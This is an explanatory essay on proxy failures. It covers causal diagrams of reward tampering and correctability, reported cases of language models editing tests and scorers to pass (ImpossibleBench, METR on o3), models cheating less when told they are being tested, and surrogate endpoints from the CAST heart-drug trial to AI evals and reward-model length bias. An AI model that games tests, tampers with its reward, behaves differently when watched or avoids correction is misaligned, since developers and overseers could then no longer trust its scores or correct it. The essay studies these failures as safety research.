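In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent predicts future states and scores them with its current reward function. A standard agent at step k maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps t, where R(S; Θ) is the reward that parameters Θ give to state S. Under current-reward-function optimization, it maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead. In the diagram, each later reward then has an arrow from Θₖ, which the agent can no longer change, instead of from the later parameters.

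This removes the reason to flip the diamond parameter. The agent values a diamond at −1 under its original parameters, so it scores gathering everything at 2 − 1 = 1, which is less than the 2 it would get for gathering only the rocks.

However, if somebody changes the parameters, the agent will use the new ones for its later decisions. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again. An agent that takes this into account when it plans has a reason to influence the parameters through its own later actions:

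A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → M₃.

If the agent steps on the user's square, it will later gather only the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1. If it walks around the user, it will gather the two rocks, for a score of 2. It therefore avoids the user, and G falls to −2, even lower than with the standard agent. Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the only incentive such an agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. That would be useful if the function were correct, because the agent would also protect it from accidents.

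Another version also removes the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂. This agent plans as if it would keep using its present function whatever happens to the parameters, so it expects 2 per step from the rocks whether or not it meets the user. It takes the direct route, which crosses the user's square. The user corrects the parameters, and the agent then gathers the diamond, so G is 1, its highest possible value. The agent is easy to correct because it wrongly predicts its own future behaviour.

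The good result also depends on where the user stands. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or look for them, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks. Like the redesigned recommender, it could also do harm without any incentive to, by stepping on a parameter square that happened to be in its path.

Which version is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes or about an agent that resists correction. The learning algorithm may determine which version they get. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of Sarsa account for changes to their reward function, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning ignore them. Ashton considered off-policy learning a possible cause of the result in the barometer experiment, but here it could help designers who want to remain able to correct their agent.

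### Three missing arrows

Everitt and colleagues state their assumptions as arrows the diagram must not contain. The reward function has to be *private*, with no arrow from its parameters to the state of the world, so the parameters can affect the world only through what the agent does. A negotiating program violates this assumption if the other side can read its code. The program could then get a better deal by rewriting its reward function to look more cooperative, even if it judged the deal by the old function.

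The reward function also has to be *uninformative*, with no arrow from the intended parameters to the state, so that knowing the parameters doesn't help the agent predict what the world will do next. This can easily fail, because people arrange their surroundings to suit their preferences. If the owner of a household robot tells it to be careful with vases, there are probably vases in the house. An agent that plans around later changes might then alter its reward function just to see how the owner reacts. The agent that ignores later changes doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it would never observe the later parameters.

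Finally, the reward function has to be *state-based*, meaning that the score it gives the state at a given time does not depend on which parameters are in force at that time. There is then no arrow from the later parameters to the reward that the current function assigns. A well-meaning designer could break this assumption by adding a bonus for having an up-to-date reward function. The agent could then collect the bonus by provoking needless updates.

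Everitt and colleagues expect that many real systems will not fully satisfy these assumptions. Still, the assumptions would be easy to miss without a causal diagram, and a designer who knows them can check each one.

### Learning what the user wants

An agent that uses its current reward function does not plan for the possibility that the function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that expect to learn more about their goal.

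In direct learning, the agent's reward depends on the intended parameters themselves. The agent doesn't know these parameters, so it treats whatever the user tells it as evidence about them. The diagram no longer contains the editable parameters or the path through them. The agent can still influence the evidence, but the evidence affects the reward only through the agent's later actions. Under adapted versions of the three assumptions, the agent's only incentive to influence the evidence is to make it more informative.

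Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that the user wants rocks and no diamonds or diamonds and no rocks. Its expected reward is 0 whatever it gathers, because the two possibilities cancel out. If it first visits a user it trusts and then acts on the answer, it expects a reward of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 per step. So it goes to the user as soon as it can, and then gathers the diamond. Forging an answer in favour of rocks wouldn't help, since the agent would know the answer was forged. In general, a consistent Bayesian agent's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later, so it can't plan to make itself believe that the user wants something easier to get.

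The weak point is the rule for interpreting the evidence. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this rule from experience, and the designers have to supply it. One proposal is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally towards the intended goal, but that assumption doesn't hold for a message the agent has corrupted. With a wrong rule, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. An agent that wants better evidence might also forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

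A counterfactual reward function avoids having to specify such a rule. The agent uses the parameters that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy, much as a path-specific objective uses the opinions that default posts would have produced. The agent's real actions have no arrow to these hypothetical parameters. In the grid, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has explored enough to know how the user responds can predict that this policy would have produced a reward for diamonds, so it gathers the diamond.

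This works only if the agent can learn how the user responds and the user would respond the same way under the safe policy. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the safe policy would not have prompted. For example, if the safe policy is to stand still and the user objects only after seeing rocks in the goal area, the agent will ignore the objection.

The table compares the five agents. The third column gives the reward per step according to the function that each agent ends up using.

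| Agent | What it does | Reward per step | Goal, G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flips the diamond parameter, gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, plans around later changes | Avoids the user, gathers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores later changes | Crosses the user's square, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Direct learning | Visits the user, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
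| Counterfactual function | Predicts the correction, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

A developer who chose among these agents by their reward would pick the one that tampers.

Designers can also combine the approaches by building an agent that learns from the user but ignores possible later changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

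### Covering the sensor

None of this protects the information that the reward function receives. In a second grid, the agent and the reward function both see only the four squares above and to the right of the agent. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the view, and the fake diamond moves with the agent like a picture taped to its camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

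With O for the observation and L for the condition of the lens, the new path is

A₁ → L₂ → O₂ → M₂.

The observation is downstream of the state, so covering the lens changes the reward without moving any diamonds. Because this path doesn't pass through the reward function's parameters, it makes no difference whether the agent uses its current reward function or a later one.

Tampering can give an agent more reward than honest work because the reward from honest work is limited. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) makes this precise for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that tampering always gives a reward of 1 and is possible in every state, while honest actions give at most r on average, with r below 1. If the agent discounts by γ per step, tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). One honest step, followed by the best possible future, is worth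 at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The agent therefore loses at least 1 − r by taking an honest step, for any γ. If r is 0.9, it loses at least 0.1.

The condition that tampering stays possible is important because people who notice tampering will usually try to stop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would therefore also have a reason to prevent people from turning it off or ending the tampering.

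An agent that shares a sensor with the reward function has some reason not to tamper with it. If the agent covers the lens, it also blinds itself, and it may need to see to earn later rewards. Giving the reward function a separate sensor removes this reason.

Africa and Ting also compared training with and without this path. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external measure of quality. The only difference was the arrow from the grade to the reward. On a summarization task scored from 0 to 1, the models' grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.55 even without the arrow, and by about 0.92 with it. With the arrow, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. Measured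 quality was about 0.20 when the models were trained without self-grading.

Language models can also end up tampering with inputs without being trained on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned several older gridworlds into text. In one, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also go to a square that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini collected an average reward of 13.26, but its score for tomatoes actually watered was 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures. The prompts did not explain the task, so the gap is not evidence that GPT-5-mini knew it was faking the result.

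Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. One is a reward function that takes the full history of actions and observations as input and rewards only the correct actions, which in the second grid are to step up, step right and stop. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but a designer who can already list the correct actions could program them directly.

Bill Hibbard suggested the more useful remedy in 2012, which is that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world instead of what it currently observes. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens can remember doing so. It also needs to keep track of the real diamond to predict what it will see once the lens is clear again, which happens in the example when adding a fifth picture removes them all. The fake diamonds then don't change its belief about the real one, so they don't increase its reward.

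Unlike the earlier remedies, this one leaves the path in place, so the lens still affects the observation, which affects the belief, which affects the reward. The remedy works because an accurate belief accounts for the fake pictures. This protection depends on the model's equations, so the graphical criterion cannot establish it. The remedy also requires the reward function to interpret the belief correctly, which may be difficult if the belief is the internal state of a neural network. Finally, the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. If no possible observation could distinguish a real diamond from a picture, training a model to predict observations does not encourage it to distinguish them either.

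The agent might also tamper with the model that produces its beliefs. The numbers (0.9, 0.1) might represent 90 per cent confidence in success under one model and 10 per cent under another, so switching models would change the reward without changing the world. As with the reward function, an agent that plans as if it will keep its current model has no incentive to switch, provided the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

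### Language models that edit their tests

A language model that writes software often has access to the tests that determine its score. If it can change them, they are an editable reward function. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in 349 programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. It told models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

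GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in which a single expected value was wrong. On a version where the tests contradicted one another, it passed 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79 per cent of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on that version. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider mix of methods.

The gridworld diagram fits test editing well. Changing a test follows the path A → Θ → M, and making the tests read-only removes the first arrow. Zhong and colleagues found that this helped particularly with models such as Opus 4.1 that had relied on editing. But models could still write code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer. This kind of cheating follows the path A → S → M, through the submitted program. Everitt and colleagues leave such gaming of a badly specified reward out of their analysis.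 Hiding the tests removes the information link from the tests to the model's decision. It reduced cheating to almost nothing but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organization that evaluates AI models, describes similar behaviour in o3, which sometimes altered tests or scoring code. In one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs. In another set, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task it happened in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher in the second set because o3 could read the entire scoring function. After o3 had produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it said no each time.

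METR also notes that models receive no reward for their scores in these evaluations. A diagram of the evaluation alone would therefore have no utility node for the score and would show no incentive to tamper with it. The incentive appears in a diagram of training, where similar scores probably determined the reward. METR interprets the cheating as behaviour that the models learned in training and carried over to the evaluations.

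*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some support for this. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. V3 exploited flaws in the tasks or their scoring in 0.6 per cent of runs, and R1-Zero did so in 13.9 per cent. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models' later training also differed in other ways. Thaman also found that closing off shortcuts in the environment cut exploits by 87.7 per cent without making the models less successful at the tasks.

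One could have predicted from the diagram that models might edit their tests and that write protection would stop them, but not how often they would do it. On a set of smaller tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 per cent to 1 per cent by changing the wording of the prompt, which left every arrow from the model's code to its score unchanged. But on one of METR's tasks, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

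Rates also vary widely among newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. By December, the safety company Gray Swan had found reward hacking, which includes tampering with the scorer, in 0.8 per cent of scenarios for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

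A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's awareness of being tested. In a small, tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. Africa and Ting raise a related concern about self-grading. A more capable model might inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it, and removing the arrow from the grade to the reward would not remove the path from the grade to the deployment decision.

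## Heart-rhythm drugs: a proxy on only one route to the outcome

A language model can inflate its score by editing its tests, but a proxy can also mislead when nobody tampers with it. Doctors once hoped to keep heart-attack survivors alive with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in a trial, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

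### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people have frequent premature beats, which start in the heart's lower chambers before the next normal beat is due. These people are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledges that nobody knew whether treating the premature beats reduced this risk. It seemed reasonable that a drug that suppressed them would prevent some deaths, because sudden death often comes from an arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Premature beats are much easier to study than deaths, because a portable recorder can count them within a day.

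The trial, CAST, enrolled people who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The investigators first looked for a drug that worked on each patient's rhythm, choosing among encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By 30 March 1989 they had started this search with 2,309 people and succeeded with 1,727. Only those 1,727 entered the main trial, so the drugs could change the proxy in everyone who took part. Each person was randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

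After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported final totals of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
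| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

After one year, 90 per cent of patients on the drugs were alive, against 95 per cent of those on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). The drugs more than doubled deaths from arrhythmia, which they were supposed to prevent. Deaths from other cardiac causes also rose, mostly from new heart attacks with shock. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so these milder problems gave no warning of the extra deaths.

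Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the results especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia. The harm would also have been hard to see in individual patients, because in someone with a damaged heart, a death caused by a drug looks much like one caused by the disease. Noticing five extra deaths per hundred patients requires a comparison group.

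The trial continued with moricizine alone. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the investigators enrolled patients between 4 and 90 days after a heart attack, and now tried to select those more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped this trial early too, because of excess deaths on moricizine in the first two weeks.

### Three explanations for the deaths

Let A be 1 for a patient on the drug and 0 otherwise. Let M be the regularity of the heartbeat, so that fewer premature beats mean a higher M, and let G be the patient's prospects of survival. A simple model with invented numbers is

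M = A + C,  G = M − 1.5A + U

where C is how regular the heartbeat would be without the drug, and U is noise. Among untreated patients, each extra unit of M goes with one more unit of G. The drug raises M by 1, which raises G by 1, but it also lowers G by 1.5 along a side path. The net effect is −0.5, although past data suggested +1.

The trial doesn't prove that this is what happened. Substituting for M gives G = C − 0.5A + U, and two other equations for G lead to the same result.

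| Explanation | Equation for G | Effect of one unit of M on G | Side path | Effect of the drug on G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regular heartbeat helps, but the drug does other harm | M − 1.5A + U | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| The heartbeat is only a marker | C − 0.5A + U | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Making the heartbeat regular does harm | 1.5C − 0.5M + U | −0.5 | None | −0.5 |

In the last two models, C is a common cause of M and G, such as the condition of the heart muscle. For any patient, on the drug or off it, all three models give the same M and the same G, so even an enormous trial of this drug could not distinguish the models.

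Which model is right matters to anyone developing the next drug, though not to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe this one. If a regular heartbeat helps, a drug without the side path would save lives, but if the heartbeat is only a marker, such a drug would do nothing. The extra deaths from heart attacks with shock suggest a side path, because suppressing premature beats would be unlikely to cause them, but the investigators could not explain the excess deaths. The moricizine result is only weak evidence against the model in which a regular heartbeat helps, because moricizine could have a side path of its own.

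### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a proxy that replaces the true outcome of a trial. A few months before the first CAST results, Prentice (1989) objected in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* to the usual practice of accepting any measurement that correlated well enough with the outcome. Prentice proposed accepting a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments affect it differently is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome differently.

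To make this usable, Prentice requires that, at any time, the rate of the true outcome depend on the surrogate's history so far but not on the treatment. If we leave out time, the criterion is

P(G | M, A) = P(G | M).

M must also carry some information about G, and the treatment's effects on M must not cancel out exactly in their effect on G.

In the CAST model, the average G of patients with M = m is m on placebo and m − 1.5 on the drug, so the criterion fails. The actual death counts are also evidence that it fails. If patients with equally regular heartbeats had faced the same risk with or without the drugs, and a more regular heartbeat had meant a lower risk, fewer patients would have died on the drugs than on placebo.

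The criterion is hard to satisfy. Prentice's main example is breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it hardly ever kill, but narrow enough that, once a woman has such a diagnosis, her risk of dying no longer depends on whether she was screened. Broadening the definition helps with the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet.

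When M and G have a hidden common cause, a failed test also doesn't show why the surrogate failed. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* illustrates the ideas behind the criterion with three diagrams, in which the treatment's effect on survival passes entirely through the surrogate, partly through it, or not through it at all. The three CAST models correspond to these diagrams, and the surrogate fails the test in exactly the same way in all three. In the model where making the heartbeat regular does harm, the drug's whole effect passes through M. Treated and untreated patients with the same M still differ, because a treated patient needed the drug to reach that M and so has a lower C.

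A more practical limitation is that checking the criterion requires data on the true outcome in patients who received the treatment. For a new drug, the surrogate was supposed to make those data unnecessary.

### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians later proposed other definitions of a good surrogate. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that, under several of these definitions, a treatment can have a negative effect on the outcome even though it has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome. They named this the surrogate paradox. The CAST model with the harmful side path is an example.

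The paradox can also lead researchers who rely on the surrogate to reject a good treatment. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) includes the case of a treatment that lowers a helpful surrogate but still improves the outcome.

VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between surrogate and outcome doesn't guarantee that a treatment moves both in the same direction, as *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts. VanderWeele identified three sources of this paradox, including confounding and a path from treatment to outcome that bypasses the surrogate. Confounding occurs in the CAST model where making the heartbeat regular does harm, because the common cause C makes a harmful M look helpful.

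The remaining source is that a treatment can raise M on average, and M can raise G on average, without the treatment raising G on average. Suppose a treatment affects G only through M, there is no confounding, and patients fall into two groups of equal size.

| | Effect of treatment on M | Effect of one unit of M on G | Effect of treatment on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Group 2 | −1 | +3 | −3 |
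| Average | +0.5 | +1 | −2.5 |

On average, the treatment raises M and a unit of M raises G. Multiplying the averages suggests that the treatment raises G by 0.5, but it lowers G in both groups, by 2.5 on average. If α is a patient's effect of treatment on M and β the effect of a unit of M on G, then

E[αβ] = E[α]E[β] + Cov(α, β).

The covariance here is −3 because the treatment raises M in patients whom a higher M harms and lowers it in patients whom a higher M would help.

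Using the same proxy to choose whom to treat doesn't solve the problem. A doctor who treats only patients whose M will rise treats all of group 1, each of whom loses 2 units of G. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) makes the general point that a treatment rule based on a surrogate can be uniformly harmful to the outcome even when the surrogate is highly correlated with it.

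*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together avoid the paradox:

- Among patients with the same treatment status, a higher M goes with a higher G.
- Whatever threshold one picks for M, at least as large a share of patients exceeds it with the treatment as without it.
- Among patients with the same M, those on the treatment do at least as well as those off it.

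To see why these conditions are enough, suppose that treated patients do exactly as well as untreated patients with the same M. The treated group's values of M are at least as high, and a higher M goes with a higher G, so the treated group does at least as well overall as the untreated group. By the last condition, treated patients do at least as well as we supposed, so the treatment cannot lower G on average.

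If treatment is randomized, the argument needs no assumption about hidden common causes. The two-group example violates the condition on thresholds because treatment lowers M in half of the patients. CAST violates the condition on patients with the same M. That condition is weaker than Prentice's criterion because it allows treatment to help through a path that bypasses M, but checking it still requires outcome data from treated patients.

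### When the proxy lies on every path

The nail factory in *Constructing Goodhart* shows how a designer might judge a proxy from the graph before anyone collects such data. The designer can safely use the number of nails to decide how many machines to run, but not which mould to use, because the mould also affects the nails' size.

Suppose each machine turns 10 kilograms of steel an hour into nails, and that a nail is worth 6 pence if it weighs 20 grams, 5 pence at 10 grams and 2 pence at 5 grams. The table leaves out costs.

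| Machines | Weight of each nail | Nails per hour | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 g | 500 | £30 |
| 1 | 10 g | 1,000 | £50 |
| 1 | 5 g | 2,000 | £40 |
| 2 | 10 g | 2,000 | £100 |

A factory with one machine and a 10-gram mould can double the number of nails it makes by buying another machine or by halving the size of the nails. The extra machine raises the value of the nails by £50, while the smaller mould lowers it by £10. A manager who controls only the number of machines can safely maximize the number of nails. If the manager also controls the mould, a higher count could result from either a good decision or a bad one.

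The general condition follows from the equations. Start with the equation for G and replace every variable in it, except M, with that variable's own equation. Continue until only M, noise terms and actions are left. An action can remain only if some path leads from it to G without passing through M. If M lies on every path from the available actions to G, no action remains, and

G = g(M, U)

where U stands for all the noise. Two actions that give the same M then give the same G. If g also rises with M, the action that raises M most raises G most. *Constructing Goodhart* calls such a proxy a bottleneck.

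The requirement that g rise with M matters even when M lies on every path from the drug to survival. In the CAST model where making the heartbeat regular does harm, M lies on every path, but raising it lowers G. In the two-group example, M also lies on every path, but g rises with M in only one group. If g rises with M for everybody and the action raises M for everybody, nobody ends up worse off.

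A proxy that is not on every path to the goal may still work. If the drug's side path lowered G by 0.7 instead of 1.5, the drug would still raise G by 0.3 overall. But the arrows alone don't show how large the side path's effect is, so somebody would have to measure it. The condition that a proxy be on every path also applies only to proxies upstream of the goal. Open-source contributions were downstream of skill, and scoring them worked when the easiest way to produce more was to become a better engineer.

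The optimizer's starting point also matters. A factory with a 20-gram mould gains from maximizing the number of nails, at least at first, because moving to 10 grams doubles the count and raises the value from £30 to £50. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that such easy gains are uncommon in practice. If a change increases the number of nails without making them smaller or weaker, everyone quickly agrees to it, so most real factories can now raise the count only by making something else worse. That may still be worthwhile if the factory was too perfectionist, but raising the count further eventually takes it past the best point.

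Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on which actions are available. Prentice made the same point about medicine, where a measure based on blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories might be enough to compare education programmes aimed at preventing lung cancer, but they would be useless for comparing pills meant to prevent it, because the pills could work without changing how much anyone smokes.

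A safe proxy can also become unsafe when someone adds an action, even if every existing arrow in the causal model stays in place. The CAST investigators could act on the heartbeat only through three drugs, each of which also had other effects on the body.

### Surrogate criteria for AI metrics

AI developers often score a system with a benchmark or another model's judgement because waiting to see how the system affects users would take too long. Since late 2025, several researchers have applied the medical work on surrogates to these scores.

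In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a company can change a product built on a language model after testing the change only offline. The alternative is an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of users. The offline score is useful for deciding whether to skip the A/B test if, across many past changes of the same kind, the effects on the score predicted the effects on users. Schultzberg calls this trial-level surrogacy and proves that it is independent of Prentice's criterion.

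Two small examples show that meeting Prentice's criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for a score to predict which changes will help users. Suppose each change affects users only through the score, but a one-unit rise in the score helps users under half of the changes and harms them by the same amount under the other half. Prentice's criterion can hold within every change, but a rise in the score doesn't help predict whether the next change will help. Now suppose each change raises the score and the benefit to users by the same amount along separate paths. Prentice's criterion fails, but the score can be used to choose which changes to release without error.

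Schultzberg derives a rule for deciding, from a change's offline effect, whether to release it, reject it or send it to an A/B test. In one worked example, with a 10 per cent limit on the risk that a released change does not help users, the rule releases 14 per cent of changes, rejects 6 per cent and tests the rest. The rule assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. This assumption plays the same role as the fixed set of actions in the nail factory.

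A biased judge can still get the direction of a change wrong. In Schultzberg's example, the judge is a model that correctly recognizes 90 per cent of good answers from the old version but only 87 per cent from the new one. A real improvement of 2 percentage points then looks like a loss of 0.25 points, and testing more answers makes this estimate more precise without correcting it.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline changes from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many readers clicked. The changes' effects on the ratings explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in their effects on clicks. The rule would have required a rise of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent every change to an A/B test. Testing every change is the right response to a poor proxy, though informativeness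 was never a very promising proxy for clicks.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) recheck the surrogate for each new system in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Using a small sample with both scores, they fit a function f that predicts a more trusted score from a cheap judge's score. They then collect a few trusted scores for every new system and test whether the prediction errors average zero. Requiring a zero average error is weaker than Prentice's criterion with the choice of system as the treatment. In the CAST model, fitting f to untreated patients gives f(M) = M, and the average error for patients on the drug would be −1.5.

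They tested five systems on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5's scores as the trusted scores. The fitted function carried over to a copy of the original system, a stronger model and a system with a different prompt. It failed for a system deliberately made unhelpful, whose trusted scores averaged 0.31 lower than predicted. GPT-5 is itself a proxy for what people want, so passing this test shows agreement with GPT-5 but not necessarily a benefit to users.

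Coding agents receive scores for how they work as well as for whether they succeed. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, treat these process scores as surrogates and ask what they add to information a developer already has. They had agents make 1,255 attempts at writing tests for known software bugs. The final check, which the agents and judges never saw, was whether a test reliably detected the bug and passed once the real fix was in place. Only 208 attempts met it.

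Four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters didn't clearly improve predictions based on cost and whether the test ran and failed on the buggy code. A judge with 32 billion parameters raised the chance of ranking a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one by 5 percentage points. Simple counts, such as the number of files an agent read, could provide more than half of that gain. The agents weren't trying to raise the judges' scores, so the experiment measures how well the scores predict success, not what would happen if someone trained agents to raise them.

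Some medical proxies can't be checked offline. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, discuss a trial in which health workers had a higher opinion of patient notes written with help from a language model, but got no better at deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. A benchmark that records only opinions of the notes can't show whether testing decisions improved, however carefully it is designed.

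AI models are also becoming surrogates in drug trials, where their predictions replace the clinical outcome. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) warns that a model can predict outcomes well without being a valid surrogate. In the setup it studies, developers train the model on untreated patients and then apply it to people before and after treatment. In the CAST model, a perfect predictor trained this way would have learned that each unit of M corresponds to one unit of G, so it would have estimated that the drug raised G by 1.

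## Answer length in reward models: a proxy that shares a cause with quality

A reward model can go wrong in the same way as a predictor trained only on untreated patients. It learns which answers people prefer from a set of existing answers. Developers then train a chatbot's language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer they prefer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

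P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Training adjusts r to minimize the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer that the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected. This loss doesn't depend on why people preferred an answer, so any feature that helps predict their choices can end up in the score. Length is one such feature.

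*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave an early account of answer length as a case of causal Goodhart failure. Informative answers tend to be longer and better. A reward model may therefore learn to use length as a sign of quality. If it does, optimizing its score produces longer answers that are no better.

Selecting answers by length would often work. If some drafts of an answer are longer because they are more informative, the longest draft will on average be one of the better ones. Length becomes a poor guide to quality when training lengthens answers without making them more informative, for example through repetition.

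Gao and colleagues used length as an illustration, and their experiments don't isolate its effect. They used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized against a smaller model, the true score first rose and then fell. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, which they also illustrated with length, since longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the training data but not beyond it.

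### When length helps a little

Extra length is not always worthless, since a longer explanation can be easier to follow. Let I be how informative an answer is and u be padding, independent of each other and each with variance 1. Length L and quality Q, the goal, are

L = I + u,  Q = I + 0.2L + noise.

In past data, the slope of Q on L is Cov(Q, L)/Var(L) = 1.4/2 = 0.7. But adding a unit of padding raises quality by only 0.2. The other 0.5 comes from informativeness, the common cause.

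The common cause does not distort the weight on length if the reward model can observe it, because a regression of Q on both I and L gives length its correct weight of 0.2. But suppose the model observes only Î, which is informativeness I plus an error of variance 0.5. The best prediction of quality is then 0.5Î + 0.45L. Length gets more than twice its correct weight because it helps predict the part of informativeness that Î misses.

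*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates a similar case, in which a hidden variable affects both content and length but people care only about content. A regression on length and a noisy measure of content gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero. Fokoué's corrected model gives length a weight of about zero, which is right in the simulation but would be wrong here.

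There are also two ways to "remove" length from a score, with different results. The first gives length no weight, so the score is I. The second makes the score uncorrelated with length. Because I has a correlation of 0.71 with L, the second method subtracts 0.5L, so the score is I − 0.5L. The table shows how much each score changes when an answer gains one unit of padding or one unit of information, which also adds a unit of length.

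| Score | One unit of padding | One unit of information |
|---|---|---|
| True quality, without noise: I + 0.2L | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Length alone: 0.7L | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Content judged roughly: 0.5Î + 0.45L | +0.45 | +0.95 |
| No weight on length: I | 0 | +1 |
| No correlation with length: I − 0.5L | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The score based on length alone rewards padding as much as information. Giving length no weight slightly undervalues a longer explanation. Removing the correlation turns a small benefit into a substantial penalty and halves the reward for information.

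### Measuring what length does to a score

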